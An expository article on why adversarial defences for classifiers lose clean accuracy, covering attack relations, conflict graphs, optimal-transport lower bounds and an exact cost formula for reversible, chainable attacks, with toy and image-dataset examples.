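# Why some adversarial defences cost more clean accuracy than others

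## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attack relation

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input: a digit to a photograph of a house number, an author to a piece of source code, "malicious" or "harmless" to a file. An attacker can often get a wrong label by changing the input in a way that shouldn't matter, such as by tilting the photograph or rewriting a loop in the code. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example, and they have built many defences that make classifiers harder to fool this way. However, a defended classifier tends to make more mistakes on unchanged inputs. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on training image classifiers, still counts this loss of accuracy among the most important flaws of the leading defence.

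The loss of clean accuracy varies widely between defences. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) reports that training networks to withstand small rotations and shifts of SVHN house-number images left accuracy on untouched images level or slightly higher. *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) reports that defending a network that identifies a program's author lowered accuracy on untouched programs by about ten points. The attackers had different powers, but the models also differed in data and training. Separating these influences requires an exact description of what an attacker can do.

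### The attacker as a set of pairs

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, describe the attacker by a relation, which in mathematics is simply a set of pairs. The attack relation $R$ contains the pair $(x, z)$ exactly when the attacker can turn input $x$ into input $z$. The reachable set of $x$ contains every input into which the attacker can turn it:

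$$N(x) = \{z : (x, z) \in R\}.$$

It always includes $x$ itself, since the attacker may leave an input alone.

Suppose a malware detector receives only four files, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each equally often. Files $a$ and $b$ are malicious, and $c$ and $d$ are harmless. The only change the attacker can make is to disguise $a$ so that the detector receives exactly the features of $c$. Then $R$ consists of $(a, c)$, $(a, a)$, $(b, b)$, $(c, c)$ and $(d, d)$, so $N(a) = \{a, c\}$ and $N(b) = \{b\}$.

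Wang and colleagues build the attack relation by listing the single edits an attacker can make, such as replacing a for-loop with a while-loop or one printing command with another, and allowing any number of them in any order. A program and its version after three edits are therefore a pair in the relation, even if no single edit turns one into the other. Here, "attack relation" always means the full set of such pairs, not the list of edits used to build it.

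### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Let $f$ be a classifier, and let $(x, y)$ be an input with its correct label, drawn at random from the inputs that occur in use. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched inputs that $f$ labels correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y].$$

A detector that labels all four toy files correctly has a clean accuracy of 1. Robust accuracy is stricter and counts an input only if the attacker has no way to produce a wrong answer from it:

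$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr[f(z) = y \text{ for every } z \in N(x)].$$

The same detector has a robust accuracy of 3/4, because the attacker can turn the malicious file $a$ into $c$, which the detector classifies as harmless. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without manipulation and the share that it gets right until someone manipulates them. In the toy case the first share is 0 and the second is 1/4.

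If $R$ pairs each input only with itself, the attacker cannot change any input, so the two accuracies are equal. Adding pairs to $R$ makes the attacker stronger, and Cullina and colleagues show that the best classifier's robust accuracy then either stays the same or falls.

A third notion leaves correctness out altogether. A classifier is robust everywhere if no allowed manipulation of any input ever changes its answer:

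$$f(x) = f(z) \text{ for every } (x, z) \in R.$$

A detector that calls all four files harmless is robust everywhere, although its clean and robust accuracy are both only 1/2.

Robust accuracy is also hard to measure. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing it exactly for a neural network is in general NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Most experiments therefore report accuracy against particular attack algorithms. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may find failures that the first one missed. The 2024 paper instead uses networks whose output cannot change by more than their input does, for which a simple calculation gives a guaranteed lower bound.

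### Four attacks and three properties

An attack relation $R$ can be reflexive, symmetric or transitive. It is reflexive if it contains $(x, x)$ for every $x$. Every attack relation here is reflexive, because the attacker can always do nothing. $R$ is symmetric if the attacker can undo every change, so that $(z, x)$ belongs to $R$ whenever $(x, z)$ does. It is transitive if, whenever the attacker can turn $x$ into $w$ and $w$ into $z$, the attacker can also turn $x$ into $z$. A relation with all three properties divides the inputs into separate groups, called equivalence classes, within which the attacker can turn any input into any other.

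| Attack | Symmetric? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a function call by an equivalent one | Yes | Yes |
| Changing pixels by at most epsilon | Yes | No |
| Adding unused calls to a program | No | Yes |
| Swapping a word for a near-synonym | Roughly | No |

A program can often get the same service through several different calls to the operating system's libraries, and the first attack exploits this. Wang and colleagues identified nearly 2,000 groups of such interchangeable calls in Windows programs. An attacker who replaces one call with another from its group can later restore the original or switch to a third.

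Research on images usually studies attacks that change pixels. The attacker may move an image by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, measured by a norm, which is a rule for the size of a change. The l-infinity norm takes the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm takes the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Any attack with such a limit is a size-limited attack. The attack relation is symmetric because distance is the same in both directions, but two allowed changes in a row can add up to one that is not allowed. Under an l-infinity limit of 8, a brightness of 100 can become 108 and a brightness of 108 can become 116, but 100 cannot become 116, because the limit is measured from the original image. If it were measured from the latest version instead, the attacker could turn any image into any other through repeated small changes.

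Wang and colleagues study a malware detector that reads only which calls a file contains, recorded as a long list of zeros and ones. An attacker can turn zeros into ones by adding calls that do nothing useful, and can add more afterwards, but can't always remove a call, because the program may need it.

Small word swaps add up, as small pixel changes do. "Clever" can become "sharp" and "sharp" can become "pointed", yet a reader would not accept "pointed" for "clever". Word swaps are only approximately symmetric. If the attacker picks replacements from a list of each word's nearest neighbours, "sharp" may be on the list for "clever" while "clever" is missing from the list for "sharp".

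### Adversarial training

The leading defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on manipulated inputs instead of, or alongside, ordinary ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as a problem with two nested parts. They wrote it for size-limited attacks; for any attack relation it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in N(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\Big],$$

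where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over inputs, and $L$, the loss, for a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. The inner part is the attack: for each training example, find the reachable input with the highest loss. The outer part is the training: adjust $\theta$ to lower the loss on the inputs that the attack found. For images, the attack is usually projected gradient descent. It calculates for every pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss, moves all pixels a small step that way, pulls the image back within the limit if it has strayed outside, and repeats.

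The method depends on how close the inner search comes to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests, without proving, that the search comes near the worst case. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images. The search is much slower for program rewriting. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the authorship work, reports that generating a single manipulated program takes minutes, and training needs a great many of them.

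### Two sources of lost accuracy

Even without an attacker, perfect accuracy may be out of reach, because the same input can carry different labels on different occasions. Wang and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files for extortion, and an ordinary zip tool: a detector that reads only certain features of the two programs may receive identical data. The most likely label of an input is the one that it carries most often,

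$$\ell(x) = \arg\max_{l} \Pr[y = l \mid x].$$

If seven out of ten programs with those features are zip tools, the most likely label is "harmless", and a detector that gives that label is right seven times out of ten. A classifier that always gives the most likely label is called the Bayes classifier, and it has the highest possible clean accuracy.

The best robust classifier is the one with the highest clean accuracy among all possible classifiers that maximise robust accuracy. The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is how far this classifier's clean accuracy falls below the Bayes classifier's. It depends only on the attack relation and the distribution of inputs and labels, not on data or training.

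In the toy example, reaching the highest possible robust accuracy requires no loss of clean accuracy. Files $a$ and $c$ are in conflict, meaning that they have different labels and the attacker can turn both into the same input (here $c$, which needs no change). No classifier can protect both, so robust accuracy can be at most 3/4, and the detector that labels every file correctly reaches that. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the unavoidable loss is 1/2. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the labels alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$, and the attacker may move a number by up to $\epsilon$. The Bayes classifier has clean accuracy 1 but robust accuracy 0, because the attacker can push practically every number into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives every input the same label scores 1/2 on both measures, and no classifier has higher robust accuracy.

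Experiments cannot measure this quantity directly. They compare a defended model with an undefended one, and the gap in clean accuracy also depends on finite data, limited models and imperfect training. The learning cost is the measured loss minus the unavoidable cost. Suppose the best possible classifier reaches 98% clean accuracy and the best possible robust one 96%, while ordinary training yields 95% and adversarial training 88%. The measured loss is then 7 points, of which 2 are unavoidable and 5 are learning cost. The learning cost can also be negative, because ordinary training falls short of the optimum too and a defence may supply information that the training data lacked. This is one possible explanation for the slight gain on SVHN. Wang and colleagues make much the same distinction between a "distributional" and an "algorithmic" trade-off.

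*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds both parts in a theoretical analysis of a simplified network that classifies a new point after reading a few labelled examples, where each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The loss of clean accuracy persists even with unlimited training tasks and examples. Robust prediction also needs more data. Ordinary prediction needs one labelled example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible result, whereas robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of coordinates.

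Earlier authors had constructed problems in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow classifiers of any shape. They prove that, for size-limited attacks and suitably well-behaved data, optimising for robustness moves the boundary between the two classes only a little, by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ if the original boundary is smooth and to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners. Some of the loss in the earlier constructions therefore came from the simplicity of the models. However, the result only concerns the boundary's position, and a small movement can still affect many inputs if many lie close to it. Their version for finite data also requires enormous samples, upwards of $10^{15}$ points with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and only ten coordinates.

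For real images, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, attribute the loss of clean accuracy to training. In four standard datasets, they found that images with different labels are more than $2\epsilon$ apart at the usual attack sizes, except for a handful of duplicates and noisy images, so an attacker cannot turn two of them into the same image. They measured only the images in these datasets, not every image a classifier might encounter.

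### Robust everywhere or most often right

The unavoidable cost is defined relative to the highest robust accuracy. Some defences instead aim for a classifier that is robust everywhere, which can lose far more clean accuracy. The toy detector, for example, must give $a$ and $c$ the same label to be robust everywhere. This lowers its clean accuracy from 1 to 3/4 but leaves its robust accuracy at 3/4, so it protects no additional files.

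Wang and colleagues give a starker example in the 2020 version of their work. An input $x$ makes up 2% of all inputs, and the attacker can turn it into either $z_1$ or $z_2$, which make up 49% each and which the attacker cannot change. Each of the three has a different correct label. A classifier that is robust everywhere must give all three the same label, so it is right at most 49% of the time, with or without an attacker. A classifier that labels each input correctly has a clean accuracy of 100% and a robust accuracy of 98%, because the attacker can cause an error only when the input is $x$.

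| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier that is robust everywhere | 49% | 49% |
| Classifier with the highest robust accuracy | 100% | 98% |

The pattern occurs in real programs. In the later paper, Wang and colleagues mention an abstract function that a programmer can fill in for two different purposes. They think that in most such cases it makes little sense to require the same label for the function and both completed versions. In the numerical example, requiring one label would lower clean accuracy by 51 points to keep the answer constant on 2% of the inputs.

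## When robustness must cost accuracy: conflicts between inputs

A classifier protects an input if it gives the correct label to every member of that input's reachable set. No classifier can protect two conflicting inputs at once. The example with four files contained a single conflict, but in a large dataset the conflicts overlap. One malicious file may conflict with dozens of harmless ones, and a classifier that gives up on that file can still protect all the harmless ones. Finding the highest robust accuracy therefore means choosing which inputs to give up.

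### The conflict graph

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, represent this choice as a problem about a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Each labelled input $(x, y)$ that can occur is a vertex, and its weight is its probability. An edge joins $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ exactly when

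$$y \neq y' \quad\text{and}\quad N(x) \cap N(x') \neq \emptyset.$$

If an input can occur with two labels, as when the ransomware and the zip tool have identical features, it has two vertices, and an edge joins them even when the attacker can do nothing.

The highest robust accuracy is the weight of the heaviest set of vertices that has no edge inside it. No classifier can do better, since protecting two inputs joined by an edge would require giving some input two labels. This accuracy is achievable because, for every edge-free set $S$, some classifier protects all of $S$. If a member of $S$ can become an input $z$, the classifier gives $z$ that member's label. If several members can become $z$, they all have the same label, because otherwise there would be an edge between them. Inputs that no member of $S$ can become may get any label.

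This freedom determines the clean accuracy, because a classifier that protects $S$ must give every input that a member of $S$ can become the label of that member, but it can give all other inputs their most likely label. If each input has only one possible label, an unprotected input therefore has to be misclassified only when the attacker can turn a protected input with a different label into it. A conflict between two inputs does not by itself force such an error. In the four-file example, the malicious file $a$ can become the harmless file $c$, but $c$ cannot become $a$. A classifier that protects $c$ and leaves $a$ unprotected can still label $a$ correctly when it is not disguised. A classifier that protects $a$ and leaves $c$ unprotected must label $c$ malicious, which reduces its clean accuracy to 3/4. Both classifiers have the same robust accuracy, and the unavoidable cost refers to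 the first, which has the higher clean accuracy.

### When conflicting inputs can become each other

The accuracy lost to a conflict thus depends on whether the attacker can turn one of the inputs into the other, or can only turn both into some third input. If the attack relation is symmetric and transitive, the attacker can always turn one into the other.

Lemma. Let $R$ be reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Then $N(x)$ and $N(x')$ overlap if and only if the attacker can turn $x$ into $x'$ and $x'$ into $x$.

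Proof. Suppose $z$ belongs to both reachable sets, so that $R$ contains $(x, z)$ and $(x', z)$. By symmetry, $R$ also contains $(z, x')$, so by transitivity it contains $(x, x')$, and by symmetry $(x', x)$. Conversely, suppose the attacker can turn $x$ into $x'$. Then $x'$ belongs to $N(x)$, and also to $N(x')$ because the attacker can leave $x'$ unchanged.

Replacing function calls with equivalent ones is such an attack. If a malicious program and a harmless one can both become the same third program this way, the malicious program can also become the harmless one.

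The lemma implies that the best robust classifier's clean accuracy equals its robust accuracy. Let $S$ be a heaviest edge-free set. Every input $x$ outside $S$ conflicts with some member of $S$, since otherwise adding $x$ would give a heavier edge-free set. By the lemma, the attacker can turn that member into $x$, so a classifier that protects $S$ must give $x$ the wrong label. The best robust classifier therefore misclassifies every input that it does not protect.

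The lemma needs both symmetry and transitivity. Pixel changes with an l-infinity limit of 8 are symmetric but not transitive. Pixels with brightness 100 and 116 can both become 108, but neither can become the other. Adding unused calls is transitive but not symmetric. Two files that each have one call the other lacks can both become a file with both calls, but neither can become the other because calls can't be removed.

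When an attacker can move an input by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, two inputs with different labels conflict exactly when they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. If the attacker can turn both into $z$, each is within $\epsilon$ of $z$, so they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. Conversely, if they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart, the point halfway between them is within $\epsilon$ of both. However, the attacker can turn one into the other only if they are at most $\epsilon$ apart. A pair between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$ apart therefore limits robust accuracy, but protecting one of the two does not force the classifier to mislabel the other.

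### Ten inputs in a row

A small example shows the effect of a stronger attacker. Ten equally likely inputs are in a row at positions 1 to 10. The first five have label A and the other five have label B. The attacker can move an input up to $k$ positions but not past the ends of the row, so two inputs with different labels conflict if they are at most $2k$ positions apart.

| $k$ | Highest robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy compatible with it | Unavoidable cost |
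|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For $k=1$, three pairs of inputs conflict: 4 and 6, 5 and 6, and 5 and 7. The first and last pairs have no input in common, so every classifier fails to protect at least one input from each and can protect at most eight of the ten. The classifier that labels all ten inputs correctly protects exactly eight, because the attacker can push only 5 and 6 across the border between the labels.

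For $k=2$, inputs with different labels conflict if they are up to four positions apart. A classifier can protect at most one input in each of the four separate pairs 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 and 5–9, so no classifier protects more than six inputs. Labelling everything correctly protects six (1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10), so it is again the best choice.

For $k=3$, the correct labelling no longer protects the most inputs. It protects only 1, 2, 9 and 10, while a classifier that answers A everywhere protects five inputs. Five is the maximum, because 1–6, 2–7, 3–8, 4–9 and 5–10 are all conflicts, and a classifier can protect at most one input from each pair. A protected A and a protected B must be at least seven positions apart, so a classifier that protects inputs from both classes can protect at most four. Protecting five therefore requires protecting one whole class and none of the other. If the classifier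 protects the A inputs, it must also answer A at positions 6, 7 and 8, because input 5 can become any of them. It can still answer B at positions 9 and 10, which gives seven correct answers out of ten.

For $k=4$, input 5 can become 9, so only position 10 can keep the label B. A protected A and a protected B would have to be nine positions apart, which is possible only for inputs 1 and 10, so protecting one whole class is still best. For $k \ge 5$, input 5 can become 10, so the classifier must label every input A. The two accuracies are then the same as for an attacker who can turn any input into any other. The relation becomes transitive only at $k=9$. With $k=5$, for example, input 1 can become 6 and input 6 can become 10, but 1 cannot become 10.

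When $k$ is small, maximising robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy, because the attacker only threatens inputs near the border, and a classifier can leave these unprotected while still labelling them correctly. Labelling every input correctly protects $10 - 2k$ inputs, while giving every input the same label always protects five. Correct labelling therefore protects more inputs at $k=2$, where it protects six, but fewer at $k=3$, where it protects four.

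Moving the border by one or two positions does not raise robust accuracy. With $k=3$, a border between 6 and 7 protects one more A and one fewer B, so the total stays at four and the classifier now mislabels input 6. Moving it one more position has the same effect. The next move, to a border between 8 and 9, gains a protected A without losing a protected B, because no protected B is left. Raising robust accuracy from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore lowers clean accuracy from 1.0 to 0.7. Someone who cares about both might well refuse that exchange. The unavoidable cost is the clean accuracy lost in getting the last bit of robust accuracy, and this loss can far outweigh the gain.

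Even for $k=1$, a classifier that is robust everywhere must give neighbouring inputs the same label. All ten inputs therefore get the same label, so the classifier scores only 0.5 on both measures.

### Computing the highest robust accuracy

In the row of ten, counting separate conflicting pairs always gave the exact limit on robust accuracy. This works whenever there are only two classes. Every edge then runs from one class to the other, which makes the graph bipartite, and the König–Egerváry theorem applies: the smallest number of vertices whose removal leaves no edge equals the largest number of edges that have no vertex in common. With $n$ equally likely inputs and at most $m$ separate conflicting pairs, the highest robust accuracy is

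$$1 - \frac{m}{n}.$$

Fast algorithms can find the largest set of separate pairs even for thousands of inputs. If the inputs have different probabilities, a standard algorithm for maximum flow through a network can solve the problem instead.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, prove a more general version that also covers continuous distributions. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here the two distributions are the two classes, which are equally likely. Each bit of probability in one class gets a partner of the same size in the other, at a cost of 0 if the partners conflict and 1 if they don't. If $C$ is the lowest possible average cost, the lowest possible error under attack is

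$$\frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

In the row with $k=1$, two of the five pairs can be conflicts, so $C = 3/5$ and the lowest error is 1/5, which matches the table. The result holds for every classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport to derive such limits.

The problem is harder with more than two classes. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input still protects an edge-free set, but finding the heaviest such set in a general graph is NP-hard. It also becomes possible for a classifier that randomises its answers to beat every classifier with fixed answers, as *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows with three equally likely inputs from three classes. Every two of them conflict, but the attacker cannot turn all three into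 one common input. A classifier with fixed answers can protect only one of the three, so its robust accuracy is at most 1/3. A randomised classifier can reach 1/2 by choosing between two labels with equal probability whenever it receives an input that two of the three can become, provided the attacker must act before the label is chosen.

Under an l2 limit of $\epsilon$, three inputs can conflict in pairs even though no single point is within reach of all three. For example, if they lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length $2\epsilon$, any two can meet halfway, but even the centre of the triangle is about $1.15\epsilon$ from each corner. This cannot happen under a symmetric and transitive attack, because three inputs that conflict in pairs can then all become one another.

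Dai and colleagues therefore add to the graph every larger group of inputs with different labels that the attacker can turn into one common input. Let $p_v$ be the probability of the labelled input $v$, and $q_v$ the probability that the classifier labels it correctly after the worst manipulation. The highest robust accuracy, with random answers allowed, is the solution of

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \text{ for every group } e,$$

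where single inputs and conflicting pairs also count as groups. The constraint holds because the classifier's probabilities for the common input add up to 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem for which efficient methods exist. For two classes it always has a solution in which every $q_v$ is 0 or 1, so tossing coins gains nothing.

The limit is hard to compute because of the number of groups. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Dai and colleagues needed about three minutes to compute it from pairs alone at an l2 budget of 4. Including groups of three took nearly three hours, and with groups of four the calculation had not finished after a day. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, so the computed error can be too low but never too high, and it is still a valid lower bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training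 Lower Bounds* (2024) notes the same for its own, faster algorithms. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows that the shortcut also works for other measures of error, including the cross-entropy loss used in most training.

Omitting the larger groups seems to have little effect on the bound in practice. At a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about three million groups of three and ten million groups of four in CIFAR-10, and none of them changed the bound. In their three-class problems, groups of three made a difference only once the lowest possible error exceeded 40%.

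They also computed an upper bound on the lowest possible error. If we put the images in random order and keep each one that comes before every image it conflicts with, no two kept images conflict, so some classifier protects them all. An image with $d$ conflicts is kept with probability $1/(d+1)$. A refined version of this argument shows that, at small budgets, the lowest possible error is not much higher than the lower bound. The two bounds begin to diverge only at budgets of about 3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 4.5 for CIFAR-10.

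### Lower bounds for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) applied the two-class theorem to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which consists of small pictures of clothes. From each dataset they took classes 3 and 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, cats and horses in CIFAR-10, and dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST. Using 2,000 images per class, they measured the distance between every pair of images from the two classes and marked pairs at most $2\epsilon$ apart as conflicts. They then computed the largest number of conflicting pairs that have no image in common.

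Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an l2 budget of 3 allows an attacker to turn nine pixels from black to white, or to change many more pixels slightly. Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) used up to 5,000 images per class and found that the lowest possible loss stays at zero up to a budget of about 3 for the digits and about 4 for cats and horses. Below these budgets, some classifier labels every image in the sample correctly, with or without an attack, so robustness on these images does not require a loss of accuracy.

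The thresholds are so high because images of different classes are far apart. Dai and colleagues measured how far an image is from the nearest image of another class. For MNIST the average ranges from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0, and for CIFAR-10 from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. An image has its first conflict when the budget reaches half that distance. The attacker can turn one image into the other only when the budget reaches the full distance, and protecting one may then require mislabelling the other. Some pairs are much closer than these averages, but for a typical image, a forced loss of clean accuracy would need a budget well above the one at which conflicts begin.

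Some classes are closer together than others. At a budget of 3, the hardest pairs of digits are 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. In CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the hardest pair is birds and deer.

Conflicts between inputs constrain robustness even less under the l-infinity norm. In the 2019 experiments, the lower bound for both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the limit reached 0.5, at which point the attacker can turn every image the same grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound stayed at zero up to a limit of 0.2, whereas the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1. These results fit the distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured.

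Trained networks fall well short of these limits. In 2019, adversarial training stopped converging at l2 budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is far below the budget of about 4 where the later calculation found the first appreciable conflicts. For images of cats and horses, the lowest possible training loss is zero at budgets of both 1 and 2. In 2021, a network trained on these images at a budget of 1 reached almost zero training loss, but its robust accuracy on new images was just above the 50% expected from guessing. At a budget of 2, robust accuracy on new images was below 50%.

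The gap is smaller for Fashion-MNIST, at least in cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. Giving two classes equal probability results in a loss of 0.693. In the table, training with "soft" labels means training the network to match the optimal classifier's probabilities, with a minimum probability for the correct class, rather than to be completely certain.

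| l2 budget | Lowest possible loss | Adversarial training | Training with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.305 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 5.0 | 0.401 | 0.451 | 0.419 |

Bhagoji and colleagues also report a loss of 0.387 for a larger network at a budget of 5.0, which is below the lowest loss possible for any classifier. If both figures refer to the same images, the attack used to test the larger network must have missed some of the worst manipulations.

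The gap grows with the number of classes. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' variant of adversarial training, to train a network on planes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At a budget where the lowest possible error is close to zero, the network's error under attack was still about 60% even on its training images, compared with 67% for random guessing.

For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues looked up the best models with a proven guarantee. On MNIST, these had an error of 27% at a budget of 1.52 and 44% at a budget of 2. On CIFAR-10, the error was 60% at a budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2. Dai and colleagues give the lowest possible error as zero in all four cases, though for MNIST at a budget of 2 this can only be true after rounding, since their calculation for three digits already found a few conflicts there. The comparison also somewhat overstates the models' error,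 because it counts every image for which the method found no proof, even if no attack on that image would succeed. Still, the differences are far too large to be explained by conflicts between images in these datasets. The remaining explanations are the models, their training and the step from training images to new ones.

### Bounds from a finite sample

All of these calculations give either the exact lowest possible error on a particular set of images or a valid lower bound on it. They tend to underestimate the lowest possible error on the distribution the images come from, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution, and usually better. The latter's error on a random sample is, on average, the same as its error on the distribution.

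For the row of ten inputs with $k=1$, the lowest possible error is 20%, but on a random sample of one A and one B it averages only 6%. Of the 25 possible pairs, three conflict. The lowest possible error is 50% on those three and zero on the other 22. More than half of the true error comes from conflicts with inputs that are missing from the sample.

The same happens with images. Dai and colleagues computed the lowest possible error for telling apart the digits 1, 4 and 7:

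| l2 budget | 1,000 training images per class | All training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 3.0 | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.7% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% | 21.8% |

The full training set has about six times as many images per class, and its lowest possible error is higher at every budget. The test set, which also has 1,000 images per class, gives values close to those for the smaller training set. Agreement between two samples of the same size therefore does not show that the estimate would stay the same with more images. The share of all possible pairs that conflict is much easier to estimate, and Bhagoji and colleagues found that it hardly depends on the sample size. In the row of ten, it averages 3/25 at any sample size. However, this share does not determine how many inputs a classifier must give up.

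To test how well a sample represents the underlying distribution, Bhagoji and colleagues used artificial data from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, for which they could calculate the true minimum loss. In two dimensions, the minimum loss on the sample was close to the true minimum. In 100 dimensions, it remained zero at small attack budgets for which the true minimum was well above zero. Points drawn from overlapping distributions still lie far apart in high dimensions, so an attacker needs a larger budget to make them meet. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so a computed bound of zero doesn't establish whether a fully robust and accurate classifier exists for images outside the dataset.

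## Attacks that can be reversed and chained

If an attack is symmetric and transitive, like swapping interchangeable function calls, the reachable set of an input is its whole equivalence class. The best robust classifier is then easy to find, and the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy has an exact formula.

Let $C$ be an equivalence class, and let $p(x, l)$ be the probability that input $x$ occurs with label $l$. If a classifier gives two different answers within $C$, it protects no input in $C$, because the attacker can turn each one into a member that gets a wrong answer. If the classifier answers $l$ everywhere in $C$, it protects exactly the inputs in $C$ whose correct label is $l$. To maximise robust accuracy, a classifier must therefore give each equivalence class a single answer, namely the label with the largest total

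$$\sum_{x \in C} p(x, l).$$

Such a classifier is robust everywhere, and its clean accuracy equals its robust accuracy, as the lemma implies. For other attacks, a classifier that is robust everywhere can have a much lower robust accuracy than the best robust classifier, as in the earlier example with $x$, $z_1$ and $z_2$. If the attacker in that example could also undo the changes, all three inputs would form one equivalence class, and the highest possible robust accuracy would fall from 98% to 49%.

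### The cost formula

The Bayes classifier gives each input its most likely label, while the best robust classifier gives each equivalence class its most likely label. The unavoidable cost is the difference between their clean accuracies:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_C \Big[ \sum_{x \in C} \max_l p(x, l) \;-\; \max_l \sum_{x \in C} p(x, l) \Big].$$

Let $l_C$ be the label that the robust classifier gives to $C$. The bracket is the sum of $\max_l p(x, l) - p(x, l_C)$ over all $x$ in $C$. None of these terms is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. The attack therefore does not reduce clean accuracy if and only if each equivalence class has one label that is most likely for every input in the class.

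Suppose an attacker can turn program $u$ into program $v$ and back. The detector receives $u$ 60% of the time and $v$ 40%, and $u$ is malicious in 90% of cases. How much clean accuracy a defence loses depends on how often $v$ is malicious.

| | $v$ malicious in 70% of cases | $v$ malicious in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely labels of $u$ and $v$ | Malicious, malicious | Malicious, harmless |
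| Clean accuracy of the Bayes classifier | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Clean and robust accuracy of the best robust classifier | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Unavoidable cost | 0 | 0.24 |

In the first case, both classifiers always output "malicious" and are right with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.82$. In the second, the Bayes classifier outputs "harmless" for $v$ and has a clean accuracy of $0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86$, but its robust accuracy is zero because the attacker can always switch to the other program. The best robust classifier outputs "malicious" for both programs and has a clean accuracy of $0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62$.

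Research on networks with built-in symmetries has produced the same formula. A classifier is invariant under a set of transformations if none of them changes its answer. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) bounds the accuracy of an invariant classifier by the average share of the majority label in each equivalence class. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extend this to inputs that are not equally likely. They define the "total dissent" of an equivalence class as the combined probability of its inputs that do not have the majority label. They prove that an invariant classifier's error is at least the sum of these values, and a sufficiently flexible classifier can reach this bound. In one of their examples, two inputs with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4 belong to the same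 equivalence class but have different labels, and the other inputs cause no disagreement, so the error is at least 0.3. Each input has only one correct label in their setting, so the Bayes classifier makes no errors and this minimum error is entirely due to invariance.

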